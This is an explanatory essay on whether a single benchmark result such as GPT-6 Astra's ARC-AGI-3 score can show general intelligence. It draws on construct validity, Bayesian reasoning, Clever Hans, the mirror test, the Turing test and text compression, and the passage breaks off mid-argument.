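# Can success on a narrow task demonstrate general intelligence?

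## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose intelligence is about as general as a person's. No instrument measures that generality directly, so people try to infer it from how a machine does on a particular task, such as a game, an exam or a set of puzzles. They conclude from success that the machine is generally intelligent, or from failure that it is not. The question is when, if ever, one such result justifies so broad a conclusion.

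People disagreed sharply about this question after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The model was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and even the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that the testers put around the model (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). ARC Prize was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (TNW, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large claims for AI,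 thought the result impressive but no proof of AGI, despite the test's name (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

People disagreed partly about what "AGI" means. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". But even if everyone had agreed on a definition beforehand, they could still have disagreed about Astra, because both numbers record only how far it got in 55 unpublished games and how few moves it needed compared with a human baseline. Anything beyond that, including whether Astra is AGI, is inference. The same problem applies to other models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from three companies above 97% by November 2026, on a test where the best model had scored 0.5% in March.

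### Four claims that a pass might support

When a system passes a test, an observer might conclude any of the following:

1. The system can do these items.
2. It can do this kind of task.
3. It has a broad ability, such as reasoning or planning.
4. It is generally intelligent.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, so it can be false even when the one above it is true. For example, suppose a program finds the best move in all 100 chess positions it is given.

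The record alone is almost enough to establish that the program can solve these 100 positions. We also have to assume that the answer key is correct and that nobody gave the program the moves.

The claim that the program can play chess already goes beyond its test results, since it covers positions nobody tried. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) call this step a generalization inference and give three conditions that together suffice for it. First, the test positions must be independent of the program, so they cannot have been part of its training material. Second, they must be independent draws from the population of positions that the claim is about; a hundred endgame puzzles from a book are a poor sample of what comes up in play. Third, there must be enough of them. A hundred may be too few, because a program that goes wrong in 3% of positions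 has about a one in twenty chance of getting all hundred right, yet would blunder about once in a forty-move game.

These worries are practical. ImageNet is a benchmark that tests how well programs name what is in a photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt it in 2019, copying the original method of collecting pictures. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same, so claims that one model was better than another still held.

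Inferring a broad ability such as planning from chess is a different kind of step, and testing more chess positions will not help with it. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) explains why, using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument that the same observations fit several rival descriptions, which differ only in what they predict about cases nobody has looked at yet. The hundred good moves fit "this program plans ahead", but they also fit "this program searches chess positions very fast" and "this program has absorbed the patterns of millions of recorded games". All three descriptions predict the same score on the next hundred positions, but they differ on whether the program could plan a house move. Choosing between them requires results on other tasks that call for planning, as well as a reason to think that chess calls for planning at all. Freiesleben and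 Zezulka treat these as two separate inferences, the first resting mostly on data and the second mostly on theory.

Reynolds's main point is that two well-supported steps do not automatically make a well-supported chain, because what the first study ends with may not be what the second starts from. Suppose a program plays strong chess, and strong chess players among people also turn out to be good planners. It doesn't follow that the program is a good planner, because the finding about planning comes from people.

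The finding about planners would be a finding about people. Applying it to the program would require evidence that the program chooses its moves in a way that resembles theirs in the relevant respect, and the two original studies would contain no such evidence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the same complaint about giving machines the bar exam or the SAT in the 2024 Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* A machine may not be able to do the various other things that a person with the same score usually can.

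The strongest claim, that a system has general intelligence, needs evidence from many different kinds of task, or evidence of how the system handles kinds it has never met. A program that really could plan, in chess and elsewhere, might still be unable to follow a story or learn a new language. An ordinary chess program cannot even be tested this way, because it can only take in positions and output moves. According to Mitchell, the term AGI caught on among people who thought that projects like Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had narrowed the field to single tasks.

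Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement together with assumptions yields an inference. In the chess example, M is 100 out of 100 throughout the list, but A grows, and each new assumption needs evidence.

### Benchmarks, narrow tasks and general intelligence

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. A *narrow task* involves only one kind of problem. Chess is a narrow task even at grandmaster level, so one can infer little about a task's breadth from its difficulty.

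Some cases are harder to classify. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of games, each of which had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being much shorter than two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too alike. Yet every game is played in turns on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with at most seven types of action. One could reasonably call these games one kind of problem or many.

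*General intelligence* is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across many different kinds of task. These two abilities don't always go together. A system trained separately on ten thousand kinds of task might be good at all of them but unable to learn one more, while a small child can do little so far but can learn an enormous amount. People disagree about which of the two is closer to general intelligence, so they will want different tests and may interpret the same score in opposite ways.

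Current definitions of AGI differ in the same way. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American, defines it by breadth of performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The ARC Prize Foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could in principle meet either definition without meeting the other. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that grades how well a system performs and separately marks it as narrow or general, but they did not say which tasks to use or how many a system must perform to count as general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities work against each other. If she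 is right, no test can detect general intelligence as a single quality, although one can still ask how many kinds of task a system can do or learn.

### What a test measures, and how it can mislead

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use intelligence as their example. If a benchmark has high construct validity for intelligence, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent. If the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. The paper divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. For GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The score therefore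 counts correct answers to particular questions, although the benchmark is presented as a measure of a broad ability.

Many benchmarks are introduced without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% of the articles that introduced them offered any evidence of construct validity. Among the articles that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a definition that is open to dispute. The scores can still be accurate, but for many benchmarks nobody has made the case that they measure anything beyond performance on the benchmark itself.

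A test can mislead in two ways. A *false positive* is a pass by a system that lacks the quality being tested, such as a program that has memorised the answers to a reasoning test. A *false negative* is a failure by a system that has the quality. For example, a clever person will fail an exam in a language she can't read, and a capable model may fail a test if the testers' software deletes the model's notes between moves.

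### Necessary, sufficient, and merely suggestive

A condition is *necessary* for something if that thing cannot exist without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees that thing. Knowing how the pieces move is necessary for playing good chess but far from sufficient.

If passing a test is necessary for general intelligence, the test has no false negatives: any system that fails is not generally intelligent, though a system that passes may not be either. If passing is sufficient, the test has no false positives: any system that passes is generally intelligent, though a system that fails may be too. Beating the world chess champion is not necessary, because nearly everyone alive would fail, including plenty of people whose general intelligence nobody doubts. It is not sufficient either, because Deep Blue did it without being generally intelligent.

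People often treat a necessary condition as a sufficient one. According to the news site The Decoder, François Chollet, who began the ARC-AGI series, argued when ARC-AGI-3 came out that a true AGI would eventually solve it, since ordinary people can. His argument makes solving ARC-AGI-3 necessary for AGI, but it doesn't follow that any system that solves it is an AGI, just as knowing how chess pieces move doesn't make someone a grandmaster. ARC Prize could therefore publish a score of 99.9% and decline to call the model AGI without contradicting itself.

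Very few real tests are strictly necessary or strictly sufficient, and most arguments about them concern something weaker. To *demonstrate* a claim is to leave no reasonable alternative to it. To give *some evidence* for a claim is only to make it more probable than it was. A pass counts as evidence for general intelligence whenever generally intelligent systems are likelier to pass than other systems are, which is a low bar. How much evidence it gives follows from Bayes' rule. Write G for "the system is generally intelligent":

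$$P(G \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid G)\,P(G) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose an observer gives a system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent before it takes a test, and thinks that 95% of generally intelligent systems would pass. If 30% of other systems would also pass, a pass raises the 10% to about 26%. If only 1% of other systems would pass, it raises the 10% to about 91%. The same score supports such different conclusions only because the false positive rate differs, and the score contains no information about that rate. Nobody can measure the rate directly, because that would require a set of machines already sorted into generally intelligent and not. People have to estimate it by arguing about whether, and how, a narrow system could have passed.

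There are four main views on that problem. The most permissive is that one task can be enough if nothing without general intelligence could do it. Opponents reply that no single task is enough, since for any task, someone may find a narrow way to do it. Chollet and others who share his view want a test to measure learning, by giving a system problems that neither it nor its builders have prepared for and seeing how efficiently it learns to solve them. The fourth view is that only breadth counts, so a system shows generality by doing well at many different kinds of task, however it acquired the skill.

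## What the comparisons with horses, fish and birds show

People who argue about these views often compare machines to animals. A sceptic says that a horse that learned to fly would still be a horse. Someone defending a machine that failed a test says that it's unfair to judge a fish by how well it climbs trees. Both remarks are sensible about horses and fish, but each applies to a machine only if the machine resembles the animal in a particular respect, and people seldom say which one.

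Some of these comparisons warn against false positives and others against false negatives. People use two more, about reaching the moon and breeding horses, to argue that rising scores may not be progress toward general intelligence.

### A horse that flies

The comparison with a horse that takes off and flies across a field comes from informal argument, and people use it to make two quite different points.

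If a horse could fly, we would learn little from its flight about what else it could do. Many birds that fly can also build nests, and some find their way across oceans. We would have no reason to expect either ability from the horse, because we know only that these abilities go together in birds. Concluding from its flight that the horse could migrate would be a false positive error.

This applies to a machine only if the machine can have the ability it displays without the other abilities that usually accompany it in people. Game-playing programs clearly can. The essay *100,000,000 CROWPOWER and no horses on the moon* puts AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, beside Kim Peek, a man with a prodigious memory, as examples of brilliance that doesn't generalise. Chollet made a similar point about his first test, ARC-AGI-1, in a post reproduced by the programmer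 Simon Willison (2025). He wrote that a system that fails the test has almost no ability to solve unfamiliar problems and one that passes has some, but that a pass "says rather little about how intelligent your system is".

Still, flying requires several abilities. A horse that flew across the field and landed safely would have shown that it could also balance, steer and judge its height. In general, we learn more from a pass when the task requires more. The comparison doesn't help us judge how much a particular test requires, which is usually what people are arguing about.

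Flight is also an unreasonable test of a horse, and marking a horse down for staying on the ground would be a false negative error. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a way of thinking that invites the same mistake about machines. People rank all intelligences on a single scale with humans as the benchmark, and then count a system that excels at only a few tasks as less than human. The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless, though he exempts the g factor, the statistical measure of how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. He also thinks it makes no sense to settle permanently on one benchmark for a scientific question, since researchers need more sensitive tests as they learn more.

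Whether a demand on a machine is silly depends on what someone has claimed about the machine. It is unfair to complain that a program sold as a chess player writes bad letters, but reasonable to ask for letters if the company says the program is generally intelligent. Nobody ever claimed that horses could travel by every possible route, so the comparison with horses is a good reply to unfair demands on specialised machines but a weak one when a machine's makers call it general.

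### Clever Hans

In the early twentieth century, a horse in Germany called Clever Hans persuaded many experts that he could do arithmetic. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he also seemed able to read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Melanie Mitchell retells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 talk at a machine-learning conference.

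Observers first suspected that Hans's trainer was secretly signalling to him. But Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied two things that the earlier observers had not, whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. In trials with number cards, Pfungst reported, Hans tapped the right number 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time when the questioner had not. In trials with large blinkers, Hans got 89% right when he managed to see the questioner anyway and 6% right when he didn't. Pfungst concluded that people gave tiny involuntary signs when the tapping reached the right number, and that Hans stopped when he saw them. Pfungst couldn't suppress his own signs even when he tried.

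Sending the trainer away was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out only cheating by the trainer. Every other questioner who knew the answer was unintentionally giving Hans the same help. Testing him on more sums wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the questioner would have known those answers too. Somebody had to think of another way a horse could get sums right, then arrange a trial in which that way would fail.

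Hans was remarkably good at reading people. His performances were a false positive for arithmetic, but they did show how closely a horse can watch a human face.

A machine can also pass a test without the ability that the test is supposed to measure, if the test contains some other clue to the right answer. Mitchell gives examples from her own research. A 2023 paper reported that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, matched or beat people on most of a set of analogy problems. In one kind, the task was to work out how the letters *pqrs* should change if *abc* changes to *abd*. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis rewrote such problems with invented alphabets, made by shuffling some letters or replacing letters with symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models tested did substantially worse, so part of the original success had depended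 on the familiar alphabet.

In a later experiment Mitchell's group gave o3, an OpenAI model, and two other models simple puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1 and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other 30% or so of cases they gave a wrong rule, or one that fitted the examples but missed the idea that the puzzle was about. This is weaker evidence than a change of alphabet, since a model may not have used the rule it stated. (The same is true of people.)

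These results make it reasonable to look for a Hans effect in a new machine, but neither experiment resembles the Hans case very closely. Hans could do almost nothing without his clue, whereas the language models got worse at analogies but kept some of the ability, and o3 usually gave the intended rule. Someone who says that a model is "just Clever Hans" is predicting that its score will collapse when testers take the clue away, and should be able to say what the clue is.

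### The fish and the tree

The best-known warning against false negatives, usually attributed to Albert Einstein, is that everybody is a genius, but a fish judged by its ability to climb a tree will spend its life believing that it is stupid. Nobody has found good evidence that Einstein said this. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2021), in *USA Today Fact Check article on Einstein attributed quotation*, pointed to a newspaper investigation that had relied on his research and rejected the attribution. Barry Popik, who traces the origins of phrases, found the saying in print no earlier than 2004, nearly fifty years after Einstein's death.

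Popik thinks it may owe something to *The Animal School*, a fable that George Reavis, the superintendent of Cincinnati's public schools, wrote in 1940. Reavis imagined a school where every animal takes the same classes in running, climbing, swimming and flying. The duck is an excellent swimmer but has to give up swimming to practise running, until its feet are so worn that it is only average in the water. The physicist Amos Dolbear had published a similar allegory in the late 1890s. Both men were complaining that schools wasted children's talents by making every child study the same things.

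At the end of Reavis's story, the pupil with the highest average is an eel that swims very well and can also run, climb and fly a little. Reavis was mocking the school, but the eel would have been the right choice if the school had been looking for the most general animal.

So the saying about judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree is a poor defence for a machine whose makers claim that it is generally intelligent. A general system is supposed to cope with many different settings, including ones that don't suit it, so an unsuitable setting doesn't excuse its failure. One failure doesn't refute the claim, since people fail at plenty of things too, but it is evidence against it, and the evidence is stronger when the setting is more ordinary.

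The defence is much better when the test's format prevents a system from using an ability it has. If someone tests a fish's memory by hiding food in a tree, the fish will never find it, however good its memory is. Suppose the tester hides the food among underwater rocks instead. If the fish goes straight back to it a day later, the tree was the problem. If the fish swims about at random, the format was at most part of the problem. Anyone who blames the format can check by changing it while keeping the demand on memory the same.

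Machines also sometimes fail a test because of how it is presented. People solve the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by looking at coloured grids. Mitchell reported in 2025 that no model did well on images of those grids, but that some did far better when testers supplied the grids as text, with a number for each colour. A tester who used only images would have underestimated how well those models could find the rule behind each puzzle. The failure on images was still a real weakness, and anyone calling such a model general would have had to acknowledge it.

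ARC Prize found both kinds of failure in one model when it tested a harness, the software around a model during a test, that researchers at Duke University had built. On a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game it scored 0% both ways. The complaint about the tree can't explain the failure on the second game. It might explain the failure on the first, although the harness may also have solved part of that game for the model.

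There are also fish that climb trees. The blogger telescoper (2014), in *That Fishy Saying of Einstein…*, mentions the mangrove rivulus, and mudskippers climb mangrove roots using their fins. The saying sounds convincing because everybody thinks they already know what fish can't do. Nobody knows in advance what a new machine can't do, and people who assume that a task is outside its nature may be as wrong as those who assume that no fish can climb.

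### A fish in front of a mirror

A different fish passed the mirror test, which few people expected any fish to pass. The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the test in 1970 to find out whether animals recognise themselves. The experimenter marks the animal's body in a place it can see only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and then touches the mark, it seems to have understood that the reflection is itself. Chimpanzees passed, and many researchers came to treat a pass as a sign of self-awareness.

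Masanori Kohda and colleagues tried the test on the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, and published the results in *If a fish can pass the mark test…* (2019). A wrasse has no hands, so the researchers put a brown mark on its throat and watched whether it scraped the mark against something. Three of the four marked fish did so after seeing themselves in the mirror. The fish did not react to a transparent mark, or to a coloured mark when there was no mirror. The researchers asked whether we should accept that these fish are self-aware or decide that the test doesn't show self-awareness.

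Gallup was not persuaded, because a brown spot looks like a parasite, and an animal that lives by eating parasites might react to one without understanding whose body it is on. In further experiments that Kohda's team published in 2022, all 14 new fish with a brown mark scraped their throats when they had a mirror, but fish with blue or green marks did not. The researchers thought this suggested that the test works only when the mark is something a wrasse cares about, which is a version of the complaint about trees, though a sceptic could take it as a sign that the fish are responding to parasites. However, the fish did not scrape themselves after seeing another fish with the same mark, which is hard to explain if the sight of a parasite is enough to set off the scraping.

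Even if the fish connected the reflection with its own body, it may not have a rich idea of itself. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued in a commentary on the first study that self-awareness comes in degrees, and that researchers should stop treating the mirror test as a line between animals that have it and animals that don't. On this view, the wrasse could have learned something true about its reflection and still have far less self-awareness than a chimpanzee.

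The comparison with the wrasse fits machines best. For a long time, the only animals to pass the mirror test were ones that people already thought clever, so nobody had to ask whether passing was enough. The same was true of many tests of reasoning while only people could pass them. When an unexpected candidate passes, we can think more highly of the candidate or less highly of the test. Thinking less highly of the test can be reasonable, though people who do so are often accused of moving the goalposts. If someone has strong grounds for thinking that a wrasse is not self-aware, its success is a good reason to trust the mirror test less.

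If scraping is poor evidence of self-awareness in a wrasse, touching a mark is also weaker evidence in a chimpanzee, unless there is a separate reason to think that chimpanzees pass in a different way. There may well be one, because similar behaviour can have different causes in different species. Mitchell gives the example of a monkey whose expression looks like a happy smile but is really a sign of terror. Likewise, someone who dismisses a reasoning test because a machine passed it should either stop relying on that test for people or explain how the machine's way of passing differs from how people pass.

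### Seagulls, aeroplanes and submarines

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French imagines a test for flight that nearly every flying thing would fail. The people of an island know only one flying animal, the seagull, and two philosophers there try to define flight. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, or as staying up, because clouds and balloons do. Nor can they define it by wings and feathers, because penguins have both but don't fly. So they devise a test instead. They watch a seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, and the machine passes only if they can never tell which is which.

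Anything that passed this test would be able to fly, but helicopters, bats and jumbo jets would fail it because they don't move quite like seagulls. French used the example to criticize the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He thought that a machine could pass only if it had experienced the world as people do, and that the test would therefore detect only human intelligence.

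We can see what is wrong with the seagull test because we know that helicopters fly. The islanders don't know this, and they can't tell from their radar screens whether a machine that failed is more like a helicopter or a pebble. We are in much the same position with an unfamiliar machine that fails a test of human-like intelligence. French's story gives us good reason not to conclude from the failure that the machine is unintelligent, but no reason to conclude that it is intelligent.

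Something similar is true of the remark that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, point out that aeronautical engineers don't aim to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons. The remark is a good answer to someone who says that a machine can't be intelligent because it doesn't work like a brain. But the argument works for aeroplanes because everybody agrees on what counts as flying. Anyone can see that an aeroplane stays up and goes where the pilot steers it.

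People don't agree in this way about what intelligence is. Suppose a model can do a thousand kinds of task, but needed far more practice than a person would to learn each one. Someone who thinks intelligence is the ability to do many things will say the slow learning is an irrelevant difference in method, like not flapping, while someone who thinks it is the ability to learn new things quickly will say it is more like failing to leave the ground. The comparison with aeroplanes can't settle this disagreement, because we have to decide what intelligence is before we can tell which of the two the slow learning resembles.

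An aeroplane can't do everything a bird does, such as land on a twig or feed itself from a hedge. So someone who uses the aeroplane to defend a machine's unusual methods can't also assume that the machine has all the other abilities a human would have.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed the question of whether computers can think, writing in 1983 that it was about as meaningful as asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that fish swim but submarines don't, while Russian uses the same verb for both. An English speaker and a Russian speaker could therefore know the same facts about a submarine and still disagree about whether it swims.

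Some of the argument over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI is like the argument over whether submarines swim, because people agree on what the model can do and disagree only on whether to use the word. But people also want to know whether a model that learned 55 small games could learn an office job. That question is about what would happen if somebody tried it, as is the question of how deep a submarine can safely go.

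### Climbing towards the moon

The remaining two comparisons are about whether a machine that keeps improving is on its way to general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI research, joked that by the field's standards the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the mistake behind such claims, which is to treat an early success as the first step towards a goal when nobody has shown that the later steps are possible. The writer Cory Doctorow has a similar joke about people who expect today's methods to produce general intelligence. He compares them to breeders who think that if they keep producing faster horses, a mare will eventually give birth to a locomotive.

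Both jokes illustrate correctly that a rising score need not be a step towards a larger goal. Models clearly made fast progress on the ARC-AGI-3 games during 2026, when the best scores rose from almost nothing to almost full marks. But a climber who reaches the top of a tree can climb no further and is hardly any closer to the moon. We would have to see whether the models also got better at other things to know if they had made progress towards general intelligence.

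The jokes work because we already know that trees don't reach the moon and that an engine isn't a kind of horse. But nobody knows how far current AI methods can go or exactly what general intelligence requires. A sceptic could have made the same mistake about early aviation by comparing the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, which covered about 120 feet in 12 seconds, to climbing a tree. In 1919, two pilots flew nonstop across the Atlantic.

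Doctorow's joke also depends on the difference between a horse and an engine. *100,000,000 CROWPOWER and no horses on the moon* recounts how James Watt explained his steam engines to customers by defining one horsepower as 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, roughly what a horse could do at a mill. A buyer could then work out how many horses an engine would replace. The engine worked nothing like a horse, but that didn't matter to someone who only needed to raise water.

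Even an exact measure of power doesn't tell us everything a source of power can do. The essay points out that a SpaceX Starship rocket produces more than 100 million horsepower, but 100 million horses probably couldn't pull a sleigh into orbit. People who measure intelligence don't have a unit as good as Watt's horsepower. The essay compares them to people who weigh horses because they don't know how to test strength, and who therefore can't tell a strong horse from a fat one.

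Since nobody can say in advance which comparison fits a new machine, people tend to pick the one that suits what they already believe. An admirer of Astra could say that the lower of its two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from judging a fish by its climbing, and a sceptic could say that the higher one came from a Clever Hans. People do make both mistakes, but neither comparison shows that anyone made one in this case. Pfungst found out what Hans could do by testing him in blinkers rather than by comparing him with other horses.

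## The view that one well-chosen task can be enough

Some people think that a task could draw on so many abilities, or be so hard, that only a generally intelligent system could do it. A single pass would then demonstrate general intelligence. Such a task would not need precautions like Pfungst's blinkers, which he used because a horse could tap out the right answer without doing any arithmetic. In terms of Bayes' rule, they are claiming that such a task has a false positive rate close to zero.

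### Open conversation

The oldest candidate for such a task is conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a game in which a man and a woman answer typed questions from another room, and the man tries to make the questioner mistake him for the woman. Turing then asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

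Conversation is a single task that can cover many subjects, because the questioner chooses what to discuss. Turing thought that questions could bring in almost any field of human endeavour, and his examples include a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, an addition sum and a chess problem. A questioner can also follow up on an answer, as teachers do in oral examinations to check whether a pupil has merely learnt something "parrot fashion". In one of Turing's imagined examinations, a machine has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. It explains that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, it replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. These few answers require knowledge of metre, flattery and how people use general phrases, and the examiner could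 have gone on to ask about anything else.

Turing treated passing the imitation game as sufficient but not necessary for a machine to count as thinking. He accepted that a machine might do badly because it thought very differently from a person, which is the worry behind French's seagull test. But he wrote that if a machine did play the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

Computer scientists later called a problem *AI-complete* if solving it would mean solving the rest of AI as well. They borrowed the term from the theory of computation, where a problem is complete for a class if an efficient solution to it would yield efficient solutions to every other problem in the class. Mathematicians can prove this by showing how to turn one problem into another. Nobody has such proofs for AI-completeness, only persuasive examples. Bar-Hillel, the logician who made the complaint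 about first steps, gave a famous one in 1960. To translate "the box was in the pen", when the box is a child's toy box, a translator has to know that it would fit in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Almost any fact could be needed to translate some sentence, so perfect translation seems to require general knowledge of the world.

### What happened when machines passed

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, reported that a machine had passed the Turing test. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then said which was the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Dolan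 (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes a later round with 15-minute chats, in which judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges in Finland did no better than chance over 36 games, although the researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

Few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was generally intelligent. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) quotes the writer Deni Ellis Béchard as saying that the achievement "barely made the news". In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Béchard complains that we keep moving the targets for AGI. Bergen took the result as a reason to rethink the test, which he said was increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

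His reading fits the details better than the complaint about moving targets does. The successful models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Without those instructions GPT-4.5 fell to 36%, although it was the same model with the same knowledge. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that played without a persona, got 21%. That was slightly worse than the 23% for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and nobody thinks that ELIZA is the more intelligent of the two. Judges mostly made small talk, and they took typing mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. (Turing had seen some of this coming. The machine in his example takes 30 seconds over its addition and gets it wrong, and he expected machines to make such mistakes on purpose.)

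Conversation was supposed to test everything because a judge can ask about anything. If judges ask about the weekend, they are testing small talk.

One response is to make the game harder. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, propose longer conversations, expert judges and practical demands such as building a website. They also distrust Jones and Bergen's judges, about a quarter of whom failed to spot ELIZA. In their own experiment, people identified a machine with a human persona 44% of the time after two minutes with a single partner. The rate was 71% when people had two partners side by side, five minutes and a bonus for being right. The most common topic was the weather, even in this harder version. The improvement is hard to interpret because several conditions changed at once and the model was tiny by current standards.

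Judges can also miss detectable differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by GPT-5. People told them apart only modestly better than chance. GPT-5 did far better as the judge, and a simple statistical model based on features such as punctuation and typos was right about 92% of the time. The study used single answers rather than conversations, but it shows that a machine can fool people without writing as people do.

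None of this means that the models lacked general intelligence, only that they could pass without it. A conversation in which expert judges really did cover everything would be much better evidence, though it would still face the philosopher Ned Block's objection that a machine could in principle look up stored replies. It would be better mainly because the judges would be setting many different tasks, even if we call them all "conversation."

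### Predicting text and compressing it

Other people have looked for a test that needs no judges. Since 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has paid people to compress an extract from Wikipedia. Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* explains that intelligence is a slippery concept but "file sizes are hard numbers". The file is now one gigabyte long, and the winning program must reproduce it exactly.

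File size might have something to do with intelligence because good compression depends on good prediction, a connection that *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) traces back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Suppose a text contains only four different words. We could label them 00, 01, 10 and 11, so that every word costs two bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1). Now suppose a predictor tells us that the next word is the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and the third or fourth with probability 1/8 each. We can relabel the words 0, 10, 110 and 111. No label is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one ends. If the predictor is right about the probabilities, the average cost of a word is now

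$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) + \tfrac{1}{8}(3) + \tfrac{1}{8}(3) = 1.75 \text{ bits.}$$

The unlikely words now have longer labels, but they seldom occur. In general, a word to which the predictor gives probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. The program that unpacks the file runs the same predictor, so it can work out the same labels and turn them back into words.

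Most probabilities aren't such neat fractions, so real compressors use arithmetic coding, which *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2009) explains. The program starts with the range from 0 to 1 and narrows it for each word in proportion to that word's probability. The compressed file is a binary fraction inside the final range. If the predictor gave the text a high probability, the final range is wide and a short fraction is enough to identify it.

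Knowledge of the world helps because it improves the predictions. In the sentence "She dropped the ice cube into the hot tea, and it slowly melted", a predictor based only on which words tend to follow "slowly" might give "melted" a probability of 1 in 1,024, so encoding the word would take ten bits. A predictor that uses knowledge of what hot tea does to ice might give it a probability of 1 in 2, so encoding it would take one bit. Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* gives a real example, a passage about the code behind web pages with twelve words missing. A reader could guess a few of them by matching patterns, without knowing any English, and several more by knowing English, but the rest require some knowledge of the subject. Hutter thinks that a program that could fill such gaps as well as a person should count as understanding the text as well as a person.

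Mahoney connects this with Turing's game. He calls text compression "AI-hard", by which he means that solving it is equivalent to solving every other problem about reading and writing language. Imagine a program that knows exactly how likely people are to write any given string of text. For a question *q*, it can then work out how likely they are to give any answer *a*:

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

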